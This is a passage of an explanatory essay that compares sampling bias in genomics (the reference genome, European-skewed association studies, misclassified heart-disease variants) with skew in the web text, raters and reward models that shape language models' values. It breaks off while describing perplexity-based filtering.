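# Unrepresentative data in genomics and what it implies for the values language models learn

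## What is being compared, and why?

Human genetics and the training of language models both draw general conclusions from samples of people that lean towards a few populations. Geneticists built their standard human sequence largely from one person's DNA, and they ran most of their searches for disease-linked variants on people of European ancestry. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and then from people's ratings of its answers. Along with grammar and facts, it picks up positions on what children owe their parents, when a lie is acceptable and how far to trust a government, and these positions reflect the particular people who wrote the text and rated the answers.

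Unrepresentative data is an older problem in genetics than in language models, and its effects are easier to measure there. Researchers can compare predictions of heart disease with who falls ill, so they were able to quantify the harm from narrow data. They have since tried building references from many genomes, recruiting underrepresented people, and testing how well findings carry over from one population to another. Nobody has an equally clear way to check a model's values, which is a reason to borrow from genetics. The major caveat is that a value can be common and still be wrong, a problem that doesn't arise with alleles because they are neither right nor wrong.

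### Variants, the reference genome and the polygenic score

A person's genome has about 6 billion letters of DNA, counting the copy from each parent, and is nearly identical from one person to the next. According to *Polygenic risk scores*, an explainer from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), an individual has roughly 4 to 5 million variants, places where the sequence differs among people. Where one person has a C, another may have a T, and each alternative form is called an allele. Some differences are larger, with a stretch of DNA missing, repeated or reversed.

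An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies in a population. A hundred people carry two hundred copies of a given place in the genome, so if thirty of those copies have the T, the T's frequency is 15%. Geneticists usually call a variant common if its frequency is above 1%, the threshold in PHG Foundation's *Unpacking polygenic scores*. An allele at 15% in one population may be rare or absent in another.

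A haplotype is the sequence of one of a person's two copies of a chromosome. Alleles close together on a haplotype tend to pass from parent to child together, so a geneticist who knows one can often guess its neighbours.

Most laboratories sequence a person's DNA in short fragments of 50 to 300 letters. Software then places each fragment where it best fits the reference genome and reports the person's variants as differences from that sequence. The reference in general use is GRCh38, released in 2013. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a composite of more than 20 people's haplotypes in which one individual supplied about 70% of the sequence. The reference allele at a given place is whichever one the donor carried, which may not be the more common or healthier form. But fragments that resemble the reference are easier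 to detect than fragments that differ from it, an error known as reference bias.

Researchers use a genome-wide association study (GWAS) to find genetic variants associated with a trait. They compare many people who have a disease with many who don't, testing at a very large number of places in the genome whether one allele is more common in those with the disease. According to NHGRI, about 60 variants are more common in people with coronary artery disease. A GWAS also provides an effect size for each such variant, which is the average change in risk per copy of the allele. The association need not be causal. Often the causal variant wasn't measured, and a nearby variant on the same haplotype serves as a proxy for it. *Transfer learning in genome-wide association studies with knockoffs* (2021) points out that the best proxy may differ between populations.

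A polygenic score adds these effects up for one person:

score = (weight 1 × copies of allele 1) + (weight 2 × copies of allele 2) + …

A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each allele. Suppose three alleles have invented weights of 0.20, 0.10 and −0.05, on the logarithmic scale geneticists use for disease odds. A woman with two copies of the first and one of each of the others scores 0.40 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.45. Her neighbour, with no copies of the first, one of the second and two of the third, scores 0 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. Other things being equal, the difference of 0.45 makes the woman's odds about 1.57 times her neighbour's. Real scores use hundreds or thousands of variants, and they measure relative risk. NHGRI gives the example of a 22-year-old and a 98-year-old who have the same high score for heart disease but different remaining risks.

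Now suppose the woman comes from a population the GWAS left out, in which the first allele adds only 0.10 per copy. Her score should be 0.25, but the calculation still gives 0.45, with no sign of the error. A score's portability is how accurate it remains in people unlike those researchers fitted it on.

### How a language model is trained

Training starts with a corpus, a body of text gathered from websites, books, forums and computer code. For large models, it runs to trillions of words. In pretraining, software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the token that came next would have been more probable, and nobody specifies at this stage what the model should value.

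Training text conveys values indirectly, because so much of it praises, blames or advises. An obituary commends a man for never missing a day's work. An advice columnist tells a reader to set limits with her mother. Other text merely assumes a norm, as when a reporter thinks it worth mentioning that a couple are unmarried. Writers in different places would finish the sentence "When her father fell ill she did the right thing and …" differently. In one place they would mostly have her move back home, and in another they would mostly have her find him a good carer. A model trained to predict the next token must favour whichever continuation is more common in its corpus, which may not be the one more common among people. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue et al., 2023) notes that people outside rich Western societies are less likely to be literate, to be online, or to write where AI companies can easily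 collect the results.

A pretrained model continues text but is poor at following instructions. Developers correct this in post-training, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them by the same next-token method. Someone has to decide what a good answer to a question about divorce looks like, so values enter at this stage too.

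Then comes preference data. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. The standard recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

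A gap of zero between two answers' scores corresponds to a 50% chance that a rater prefers the first, and a gap of one point corresponds to about 73%. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer the answer that tells a young man to follow his own career over his parents' wishes, the best-fitting gap is about 1. In a population where 73 of 100 prefer the opposite advice, it is about −1. Pooling nine raters from the first group with every one from the second gives a fitted gap of about 0.77, so the smaller group weakens the majority's preference but doesn't come close to reversing it. Pooling the groups equally gives a gap of zero, which is what a developer would also see if every rater were indifferent.

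The last step is preference optimisation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Developers also use AI systems to judge some answers against a written list of principles, which moves the choice of values from the raters to whoever writes the list.

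OpenAI's researchers acknowledged the method's limits when they described it in 2022. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, quote them as saying that they aligned their model to "a specific human reference group for a specific application", and that it reflected their own preferences as well as their labellers'. Test datasets have the same limitation. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 study, used test datasets that are all in English and, as the paper acknowledges, carry the social norms of their sources.

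### WEIRD samples and the World Values Survey

Psychologists debated unrepresentative data before AI researchers did. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that psychology was presenting findings about North American undergraduates as findings about humanity. They called the overrepresented population WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). According to *Culture and Attention*, they argued that such people are a small share of humanity and unusual in many respects.

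The five WEIRD traits don't always occur together, and education seems to matter on its own. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* (2026) used survey answers from 268,992 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people had values closer to those of the English-speaking countries and Western Europe. Income did not show the same pattern. A panel of graduates from forty countries is therefore likely to have less varied values than the list of countries suggests, which matters when AI companies recruit raters who are educated and online.

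To tell whether a corpus or a group of raters is skewed, one needs a record of what people in general value. The usual choice is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has questioned over 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* from the Policy Institute at King's. Its questions cover subjects including trust in strangers, confidence in institutions, democracy, immigration and gender equality. Interviewers mostly question people face to face in their homes. According to WVS Indonesia, the survey's team in that country, the sample must be representative of adults and cover at least 95% of the national population.

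The survey's seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, with some late additions, and an eighth began in January 2024. Combined with the European Values Study, its sister survey, the seventh wave covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions. Merging all waves of both surveys gives the Integrated Values Survey, which has 466 national surveys from 118 countries and territories, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

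Because most questions have a fixed set of answers, researchers can put the same questions to a language model and compare the results. Atari and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each question from OpenAI's GPT, to get something like a national sample to compare with the human ones. The survey records only what people are willing to tell an interviewer, in categories that someone else chose, and it gives little evidence of how they would weigh two values against each other in a hard case. Answers also reflect genes and personal experience as well as culture, as Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*.

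### The proposed correspondences

| Genetics | Language models | What the two have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reference genome | Default model behaviour: the answer a model gives when the user mentions no culture or viewpoint | A baseline from a narrow source, against which other people appear as departures |
| GWAS sample | Corpus, or the raters behind the preference data | The people whose data fix the estimates |
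| Polygenic score | Reward model | One number, computed with weights fitted on one group and applied to others |
| Portability across ancestries | Portability across cultures | How well the predictor works on people unlike that group |

The comparison is strongest in the last two rows, because they describe a problem that statisticians already treat as general. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, call it dataset shift, meaning that the data used to train a system are distributed differently from the data it meets in use. This can happen to a reward model as easily as to a polygenic score. But a polygenic score predicts an event that will or will not occur, such as a heart attack, while a reward model predicts a judgement. Its accuracy in a new culture can therefore only mean agreement with the raters there, which may be the wrong goal.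 Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, warn that the risk of reproducing discriminatory beliefs rises as models represent more cultures.

The second row needs a qualification because each participant enters a GWAS once, whereas one prolific blogger may contribute a million words to a corpus and most of the world's people contribute none. The corpus is therefore a sample of writing, and only the raters are a sample of people in the geneticist's sense.

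The comparison in the first row is the loosest. GRCh38 is a sequence that stays fixed until a consortium revises it. A model's default behaviour results from all of its training and any instructions the company adds, and a user can often change it with a sentence ("answer as a devout Catholic would"). The remaining similarity is that the default serves people unequally, since some users get answers that suit them without asking and others have to ask.

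### Precedents for the comparison

Parts of this comparison have already been published. Writers on medical AI cite genomics as a warning, and Chen and colleagues list genetic variation among the sources of bias in clinical algorithms. *A systematic review on the generative AI applications in human medical genetics* comes closer, discussing both the English-centredness of biomedical language models and the European skew of GWAS. It discusses both in terms of whether the tools work for patients.

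Research on cultural values has borrowed a measure from genetics. Muthukrishna and colleagues took F_ST, which geneticists use to measure the distance between populations, and applied it to the World Values Survey, treating questions as places in the genome and answers as alleles. Atari and colleagues then used the resulting distances to ask which populations GPT most resembled. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with three later models' descriptions of national cultures. These studies use the measure from genetics but not the field's remedies for unrepresentative data.

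Research on pluralistic alignment looks for ways to fit AI systems to differing human values instead of a single average, but it does not draw on genetics. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) objects to aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default", and *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises the assumption that a small set of annotators can speak for everyone. Both criticisms would be familiar to geneticists, whose data are also unrepresentative.

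No one appears to have published a comparison of reward models with polygenic scores, or asked what the equivalent of a pangenome (a reference made from many people's genomes) would be for values. Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI*. They note that people of European ancestry make up over 78% of participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS) but 16% of the world's population, and argue that models pretrained on such data will carry the skew into every later use. They briefly add that language models over-represent dominant cultural perspectives, but their concern is medical. They warn that models trained on biased literature will keep overemphasising findings about people of European descent.

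## How did narrow reference data mislead geneticists?

Narrow data led geneticists into three kinds of error. Alignment software lost or misread DNA that differed from the reference genome. Laboratories told patients with a heart condition that a harmless variant had caused it, because the researchers who first linked the variant to the condition had included too few Black people in their comparison group. Researchers also missed links between genes and disease when their studies didn't include people who carried the relevant variants. Each kind of error takes different data to correct, so fixing one may do little for the other two.

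### Reads that fail to align

Alignment software places each read, a short fragment of sequenced DNA, by first looking up short stretches of it in an index of the reference to find possible positions. It then compares the whole read with the reference at each position and deducts points for every letter that is different, missing or extra. The software assigns the read to the position with the best score, or leaves it unplaced if every score is too low. A second program, the variant caller, then counts how many reads carry each allele at each position along the genome.

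The bias comes from the scoring, which penalizes a read for any allele other than the reference allele, even if the read is a perfect copy of the person's DNA. One penalty rarely matters, but if the read also contains a sequencing error, or a second variant a few letters away, its score may drop below the threshold.

Suppose a man has the reference allele on one haplotype and a different allele on the other, and a sequencing machine produces 50 reads of each. All 50 reads with the reference allele align, but 10 of the 50 with the other allele don't. The variant caller counts 50 against 40, so the non-reference allele's share is 40/90, or 44%, instead of 50%. That is close enough for the caller to report correctly that he has both alleles. Where the genome is harder to align, 40 of the 50 might fail. The share would then be 10/60, or about 17%, and the caller could treat the remaining 10 reads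 as sequencing errors and report two copies of the reference allele.

Insertions are worse. Suppose the man has 1,000 extra letters at a place where the reference has none, and the reads are 150 letters long. A read can overlap the insertion in 1,149 ways, and in 851 of them (74%) it lies entirely inside. Those reads have no correct position in the reference, so the software discards them or places them at a similar sequence elsewhere, where they may show up as false variants. The remaining reads straddle one edge of the insertion, so part of each one matches the reference. A good variant caller can use these reads to detect the insertion, but not to determine most of its sequence.

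*One reference genome is not enough* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt by Audano and colleagues to measure how much DNA goes missing this way. They examined 15 people's genomes using a newer technology with much longer reads, and found 99,604 structural variants, which are differences of more than 50 letters. All 15 people shared 2,238 of these, and another 13,053 were present in more than half of them. At those 15,000 or so places, the reference has either an unusual form or a mistake. Adding the newly found sequences to the reference made it possible to place 2.6% of the short reads that had previously failed to align. That is a small share, but the added sequences contained 68,656 alternative alleles that nobody could have described before, because there had been no reference sequence to compare them with.

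Some of the mistakes came from how laboratories built the reference. They cut donors' DNA into large pieces, grew copies of each piece in bacteria, and used a map of the chromosomes to choose overlapping pieces that covered the genome. They then broke these up, sequenced the fragments and joined the results. Each piece came from one haplotype of one donor, so the finished sequence switches between donors, although one donor supplied most of it. Audano's team found 34 places where a join between pieces coincided with an insertion that all 15 people carried. At one of them, in the gene *NUTM1*, the original assemblers had joined two pieces wrongly and left out about 2,000 letters.

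Some of GRCh38's defects have causes other than its reliance on a few donors. According to Folland and colleagues, its chromosomes still have gaps totalling about 150 million letters, and another 59 million letters are computer simulations of stretches that nobody could assemble. Most of the missing and simulated DNA is highly repetitive, and older machines couldn't handle it in anyone's genome. In 2022 a consortium filled in the missing 8% with T2T-CHM13, the first complete human genome sequence.

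But T2T-CHM13 is also a single genome, so its completeness doesn't remove reference bias. Folland and colleagues cite estimates that GRCh38 lacks up to 10% of population-specific sequence, and that one person may carry between 0.16 million and 14.2 million letters of sequence that aren't in the reference. They also report that over two-thirds of structural variants have gone undetected in short-read data because the reference doesn't include the alternative forms. GRCh38's curators added 261 alternative sequences for the most variable regions, an approach that pangenomes take further, but most alignment programs can't use these sequences properly, and many analyses leave them out.

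Reference bias affects everyone to some extent, because everyone carries non-reference alleles, but it probably affects people of African ancestry more. According to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026), the average African genome has about a million more variants than the average non-African one, so more of its reads lose alignment score for differing from the reference.

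### Harmless variants that laboratories reported as harmful

Even when software detects a variant correctly, someone has to decide what it means. A useful clue is how common the variant is in the general population. *Ancestry, race and ethnicity* (Redman, Horton and colleagues, 2023) explains that if a common variant caused a rare disease, the disease would not be rare. This clue only works if researchers have sampled a population where the variant is common.

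In *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016) investigated misdiagnoses involving hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an unexplained thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. About one person in 500 has the disease. Some have no symptoms, while others develop heart failure, and it is best known for killing young athletes. Doctors often test a patient's genes for the variant responsible so that they can check relatives for it.

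The team took variants that an expert-curated database listed as causing the disease and looked for them in the Exome Sequencing Project, which had sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 4,300 white and 2,203 Black Americans. They found 94 of the variants, in far more people than could have the disease. Five variants accounted for 74% of the excess, and all five were significantly more common among Black Americans. Depending on the variant, between 2.9% and 27.1% of Black participants carried it, compared with 0.02% to 2.9% of white participants. The other 89 variants together showed no significant difference between the groups.

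The most common of the five variants, K247R in the gene *TNNT2*, shows how implausible the database entries were. About 0.2% of people have the disease, but 27.1% of Black participants had the variant. Even if every Black American with the disease carried K247R, only about 0.7% of carriers (0.2/27.1) would have it.

Manrai and colleagues then searched the records of a genetic testing laboratory in Boston for patients affected by these errors. Between 2005 and 2007, the laboratory had told seven patients that they had a pathogenic or presumed pathogenic variant that it later reclassified as benign. Three had the variant P82S in the gene *TNNI3*, and four had G278E in *MYBPC3*. Five of the seven had African ancestry, and the records didn't give the ancestry of the other two. In five of the seven reports, the benign variant was the most serious finding. Six more patients received reports that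 listed one of these variants as debated or of unknown significance.

Nine of these 13 patients had a clinical diagnosis of the disease, so for most of them the error was about its cause. The error was more dangerous for their families. A brother with the same variant might give up sport and have years of heart scans for no reason. Doctors might tell a sister without it that she needed no more checks, even though the real cause in the family was still unknown. The laboratory's records did not show whether anyone had told the families about the correction.

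Both mistakes began in small studies. The study that implicated P82S compared 31 patients with 85 controls, and the one that implicated G278E compared 197 patients in France with 100 controls. Neither explicitly included people of African ancestry, but one of the French researchers told Manrai and colleagues that some of the patients had African ancestry. If nearly all the controls were European, a harmless variant that is common among Black people would appear in the patients and not in the controls, just as a harmful one would.

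To see how easily a more mixed control group would have prevented this, the team ran simulations with G278E. Its frequency is 1.57% among Black Americans and 0.0122% among white Americans. Their results correspond to the chance that at least one copy turns up among the controls:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.0157)^(2 × Black controls) × (1 − 0.000122)^(2 × white controls)

The calculation doubles the number of controls because each person has two copies of the gene. With 200 white controls, the chance is about 5%. It rises to 49% if 20 of the 200 are Black, close to the 50% that Manrai and colleagues report, and to about 86% if 60 are Black.

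This calculation is probably a little optimistic. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy can go unnoticed for years, so one carrier among apparently healthy controls wouldn't prove that a variant is harmless, and a cautious laboratory would want to see several. Rarer variants also need much larger samples. For a harmless variant with a frequency of 0.1%, a group of 66 people of Mexican ancestry from a widely used public dataset gives only a 12% chance of ruling it out as a cause of disease. The 5,203 people of African ancestry in a later database make that almost certain. Still, the calculation supports the main point that a few dozen more Black controls would have given the original researchers a good chance of spotting their mistake.

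Guidelines recommended that laboratories compare patients with controls of the same ancestry. Manrai and colleagues object that matching is often imperfect, and that data from any population can show that a variant is harmless. For example, a Spanish study first implicated K247R in heart disease, but a quarter of Black Americans carry the variant without the disease, so it is very unlikely to be the cause in a Spanish patient.

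Corrections spread slowly. In 2016, years after better frequency data became available, the expert-curated database still had four of the five variants in its most harmful category. Reference databases are now much larger, and the largest, gnomAD, has sequences from 807,162 people, but averages in such databases can still mislead. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine found that a variant that looks rare across a population of mixed ancestry may be common on the stretches of DNA that people inherited from ancestors on one continent and almost absent from the rest.

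Missing data can also make a genetic test inconclusive. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a comparison of cardiomyopathy tests in which 39.8% of results were inconclusive for patients from underrepresented groups, against 24.6% for white patients. Narrow reference data only partly explain such gaps. Redman and colleagues describe a British study of developmental disorders in which the odds of a diagnosis were about half as high for participants of African ancestry, mainly because laboratories more often had no DNA from these participants' parents for comparison. A lack of suitable frequency data also contributed.

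### Associations that nobody found

Nobody can list the associations that geneticists have missed, so the best evidence comes from discoveries that a purely European study would probably not have made. The standard example is *PCSK9*, a gene whose protein reduces the liver's ability to clear LDL cholesterol from the blood. Some people have a variant that disables one of their two copies of the gene, which gives them lower cholesterol and less heart disease.

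Researchers discovered these protective variants among African Americans. *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* (2026), which uses the case to argue for more diverse samples in psychiatry, gives their combined frequency as 2% in African Americans and under 0.1% in European Americans. The discovery led drug companies to develop alirocumab and evolocumab, which block the protein. Bentley, Callier and Rotimi (2020), in *Evaluating the promise of inclusion of African ancestry populations in genomics*, stress that the drugs' benefits extend well beyond African Americans.

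The difference in frequency affects whether a GWAS can detect the variant. If 2% of people are carriers, a study of 5,000 has about 100 of them, enough to show that their cholesterol is lower. If under 0.1% are, the same study has fewer than five carriers. A study's power to detect a rare variant with a given effect depends roughly on the number of participants multiplied by the variant's frequency, so a variant that is 20 times rarer needs a sample about 20 times larger. If the variant is absent from the population studied, a larger sample won't help.

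Few genetic findings lead to a drug, as *PCSK9* did, but there are other cases in which the carriers were mostly outside Europe. *Driving Global Health equity and precision medicine through African genomic data* (Ojewunmi and Fatumo, 2025) gives the example of *APOL1*, a gene with variants that raise the risk of kidney disease and are particularly common in people of West African descent. *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics* (Navoly) describes a damaging variant in *TNNT2* that raises the risk of heart failure. Researchers found it in a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people and could not have detected it in a European sample. The harmless K247R variant is in the same gene, so narrow data can lead geneticists to blame one variant in a gene and overlook another.

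The GWAS Catalog, the main public record of such studies, provides a broader measure. *A standardized framework for representation of ancestry data in genomics studies* (Morales, Welter and colleagues, 2018) found that people of African ancestry made up 2.4% of the catalog's participants but contributed 7% of its associations. For Europeans the figures were 78% and 54%. The African-ancestry samples therefore yielded about four times as many associations per participant. New African participants would not necessarily add associations at that rate, because the first studies of any population pick up the strongest associations and very large samples then have to search for weaker ones. The greater genetic diversity of African populations probably explains some of the difference too, but these totals can't separate the two effects.

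### How European were the samples?

*Bridging genomics' greatest challenge* (Corpas, Pius and colleagues, 2024) traces the first count to Need and Goldstein, who put the European share at 96% in 2009. Later counts have moved up and down. *Diversity in Genomic Studies* (Fatumo, Chikowore and colleagues, 2022) gives 81% for 2016 and 86.3% for June 2021. The University of Oxford's GWAS Diversity Monitor website showed 89.3% at its launch in March 2020 and 95.7% at a later date. The most recent dated figure is 90.5%, for mid-2025.

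| Date | European share | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 96% | Corpas and colleagues | Early count from the GWAS Catalog |
| 2016 | 81% | Fatumo and colleagues | GWAS Catalog |
| November 2017 | 78% | Morales and colleagues | GWAS Catalog, exclusively European samples |
| March 2020 | 89.3% | University of Oxford | Diversity Monitor |
| June 2021 | 86.3% | Fatumo and colleagues | GWAS Catalog, mixed samples listed separately |
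| September 2024 | 94.5% | Corpas and colleagues | Diversity Monitor |
| Mid-2025 | 90.5% | Pomales-Matos and colleagues | All GWAS participants, with repeat counting |

These numbers don't form a single trend, although writers often quote them as if they did. Redman and colleagues give 95.2% and 86% in the same article. The often-quoted 79% is close to what Morales and colleagues counted when the Catalog was much smaller.

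Most of the disagreement comes from counting the same people repeatedly. The Diversity Monitor counts a participant once for every study that uses their data. Corpas and colleagues point out that in 2021 it showed 3,675.9 million participants in the United Kingdom, a country of 67 million people. Many studies use UK Biobank, a research database whose participants are mostly of European descent, and one publication can now contain thousands of studies. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* (Cerezo, Sollis and colleagues, 2024) reports that 82% of the studies added to the catalog in 2023 were of molecules such as proteins, fats and other products of metabolism.

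Suppose researchers measure 3,000 blood proteins in 50,000 British volunteers of European ancestry, and only blood pressure in 50,000 Nigerians. Half of the volunteers are African, but the British group generates 3,000 studies and the Nigerian group one, so counting each volunteer once per study makes the total 99.97% European. A few large projects can therefore shift the European share by several points in either direction, so the fall from 94.5% to 90.5% is weak evidence that recruitment has improved.

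The reported share of each ancestry also depends on how unclear cases are handled. Morales and colleagues could not assign an ancestry to 6% of the people they counted. Leaving those people out would have raised the European share from 78% to 83%. Fatumo and colleagues likewise keep samples of several ancestries, 4.8% of the total, in a separate category.

The trend looks more hopeful when we count studies instead of participants. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (2026) found that 23.2% of studies before 2017 had more than 10% non-European participants, and that the proportion had risen to 35.1% by the end of 2024. Both trends can be real because more researchers are including other populations, while reuse of the big European datasets has grown even faster.

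The representation ratio divides a group's share of the sample by its share of the world's population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. Europeans make up 79% of participants and 16% of the world's population, so their ratio is about 4.9. With the mid-2025 figure, it is 5.7. If every participant were European, a 16% population share would give the highest possible ratio, 6.25. For research on polygenic scores, Bentley and colleagues cite ratios of 4.6 for people of European ancestry and 0.17 for people of African ancestry, a difference of about 27 times.

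Even a sample proportional to population could miss much of Africa's genetic diversity, which is greater than any other continent's. Broad ancestry labels can also hide gaps. Fatumo and colleagues note that the 1.1% of participants who had African ancestry in 2021 were mainly African Americans, whose ancestors came largely from one of Africa's five major ethnolinguistic divisions. More than 90% of the continent's ethnolinguistic groups had no genetic data.

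### Was there a good reason for narrow samples?

Geneticists had a technical argument for studying one population at a time, which was to avoid false associations caused by population structure (subgroups with different allele frequencies). If the subgroups also differ in how often they get a disease, for whatever reason, an allele with no effect on the disease can appear to cause it.

Suppose a researcher pools two groups of 1,000 people. In the first, an allele has a frequency of 80% and 200 people have a disease because of their diet. In the second, the allele's frequency is 20% and 100 people have the disease. The allele has no effect in either group. But two-thirds of the 300 patients come from the first group, compared with fewer than half of the 1,700 healthy people, so the allele's frequency is 60% among the patients and 48% among the healthy. A GWAS tests so many variants that thousands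 of them could show differences like this.

Cerezo and colleagues describe the common precaution of analysing a genetically homogeneous group. In the invented case, this works perfectly for either group, because patients and healthy people within each group have the same allele frequency. A researcher could therefore analyse the two groups separately and combine the estimates, so the precaution is no reason to keep the European group and drop the other.

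Researchers often excluded non-European participants even when their data already existed. According to Corpas and colleagues, UK Biobank classes about 35,000 of its participants as non-European, and researchers regularly exclude them. Bentley and colleagues make the same complaint and add that these samples were large enough to analyse on their own. Fatumo and colleagues accept that researchers justified leaving people out partly by citing worries about population structure and a lack of expertise in handling it, but argue that suitable methods now exist.

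One such method is to calculate each person's position along the main directions of genetic variation in the sample and adjust for it. Another, the mixed model, accounts for how genetically similar each pair of participants is. Neither is perfect. *Data simulation to optimize frameworks for genome-wide association studies in diverse populations* (2025) warns that current mixed models may not fully remove the problem, especially where ancestry at a particular place in the genome is correlated with environment. This is particularly difficult to correct for in people of mixed descent, such as many Latin Americans, because adjusting for their overall ancestry doesn't capture which ancestors a given stretch of DNA came from. The argument for caution is strongest here, although it supports developing better methods more than leaving such people out.

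Restricting a sample to Europeans isn't a complete safeguard either. Navoly notes that genetic ancestry varies continuously and that researchers choose the boundaries between groups somewhat arbitrarily, so a "European" sample has structure of its own. Corpas and colleagues warn that when researchers pool populations and one is far larger than the rest, the analysis leans towards effects found in that population and can hide a variant that matters only in a smaller one.

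Population structure was therefore a good reason to analyse groups separately, but a poor reason to study only one of them. Convenience and money probably explain more of the skew. Corpas and colleagues cite an estimate that 72% of participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland. Fatumo and colleagues point to better funding in Europe and America, and to researchers repeatedly using databases such as UK Biobank because they are easy to access.

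## Whose writing and whose judgements do language models learn from?

Like geneticists, developers of language models tend to use the data that is easiest to get. Most start with text from Common Crawl, a free archive of public web pages whose October 2026 collection alone has 2.16 billion pages. Developers then discard much of the text, pay people to compare the model's answers, and often add text generated by other models. Each of these steps leaves out some people's writing or opinions.

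### From speakers to web pages

A crawler can only collect published text, and some languages have far more of it than others. Wikipedia has 341 active language editions, of which 53 are in African languages. According to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), those 53 together hold less than 5% of the encyclopedia's 65 million articles, and the Afrikaans edition has more articles than the one in Swahili, the most widely spoken indigenous African language. Coverage of people is also uneven across languages. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) found that editors of Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, had listed Czech as a language of 7.4% of the people in it and Hindi as a language of 0.17%.

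*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compares languages' shares of the pages in an early 2026 crawl with their numbers of speakers, including second-language speakers. These figures are enough to calculate the same representation ratio for languages that geneticists calculate for ancestry. English has 41.06% of the pages and about 1.5 billion speakers, or 18.1% of a world population of 8.3 billion, so its ratio is 41.06/18.1, or about 2.3. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly different shares for English (42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers), which also produce a ratio of about 2.3.

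| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of world population | Share of pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 10 | 0.12% | 1.15% | 9.5 |
| English | 1,500 | 18.1% | 41.06% | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 370 | 4.5% | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| Tamil | 85 | 1.0% | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.96% | 0.010% | 0.01 |

English has nearly 50 times as many pages per speaker as Tamil and about 220 times as many as Tagalog. But Czech has four times as many as English, and Finnish and Icelandic also have more, partly because so many people speak English as a second language. The skew therefore seems to favour wealthy, well-connected countries as well as English.

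These ratios are rough. Common Crawl assigns each page one main language, using software that can detect 160, and Burkert and colleagues warn that it probably undercounts languages with non-Latin scripts, which would include Tamil. The Tagalog figure understates how much Filipinos write, because much of the Philippine web is in English. The ratios also depend on whether one counts pages or sites. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites, well above its share of pages. According to OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), about 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages on average, so a hotel chain, for example, can add pages in five languages without adding new points of view.

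Web addresses give a rough idea of where pages come from. About 45% of the pages that Common Crawl collected in 2026 have an address linked to a continent, such as .de for Germany. Europe accounts for about two-thirds of those pages and Africa for 1.3%. Most pages without such an address end in .com or .net, which people use everywhere.

Open corpora made from these crawls have similar gaps. FineWeb2, which contains more than 4 billion documents in languages other than English, is 13.3% Russian and 7% French, while all African languages together make up less than 0.5%. Datasets built specifically for AI may be even more English than the web. Wilson and colleagues analysed about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and found that English had a 57.4% share and Chinese 1.0%. However, uploaders declare the languages themselves, and many don't declare any.

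When a language has little text online, one institution can supply much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that 17.8% of FineWeb2's Uyghur pages come from state media, compared with 0.2% of its Chinese pages. Crawling and filtering may explain some of this difference. Adding more Uyghur text from the same outlets would raise Uyghur's share of the data without adding the views of any more Uyghurs.

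Common Crawl is trying to broaden its coverage. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 volunteers had helped add more than 4,700 non-English addresses to the list its crawler starts from. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) says the foundation aims for a dataset that is representative of the open web. But even a perfect sample of the web would leave out people who publish nothing on it. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) notes that Common Crawl's published statistics describe the pages it collected but do not model what those pages are a sample of.

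### What filters remove

A raw crawl is full of menus, spam and duplicate pages, so developers filter it before training. One common filter works rather like alignment software, which drops a stretch of DNA that differs too much from the reference genome. Developers train a small language model on text they consider good, such as Wikipedia, and use it to calculate each page's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are:

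perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the small model gives to the page's tokens)

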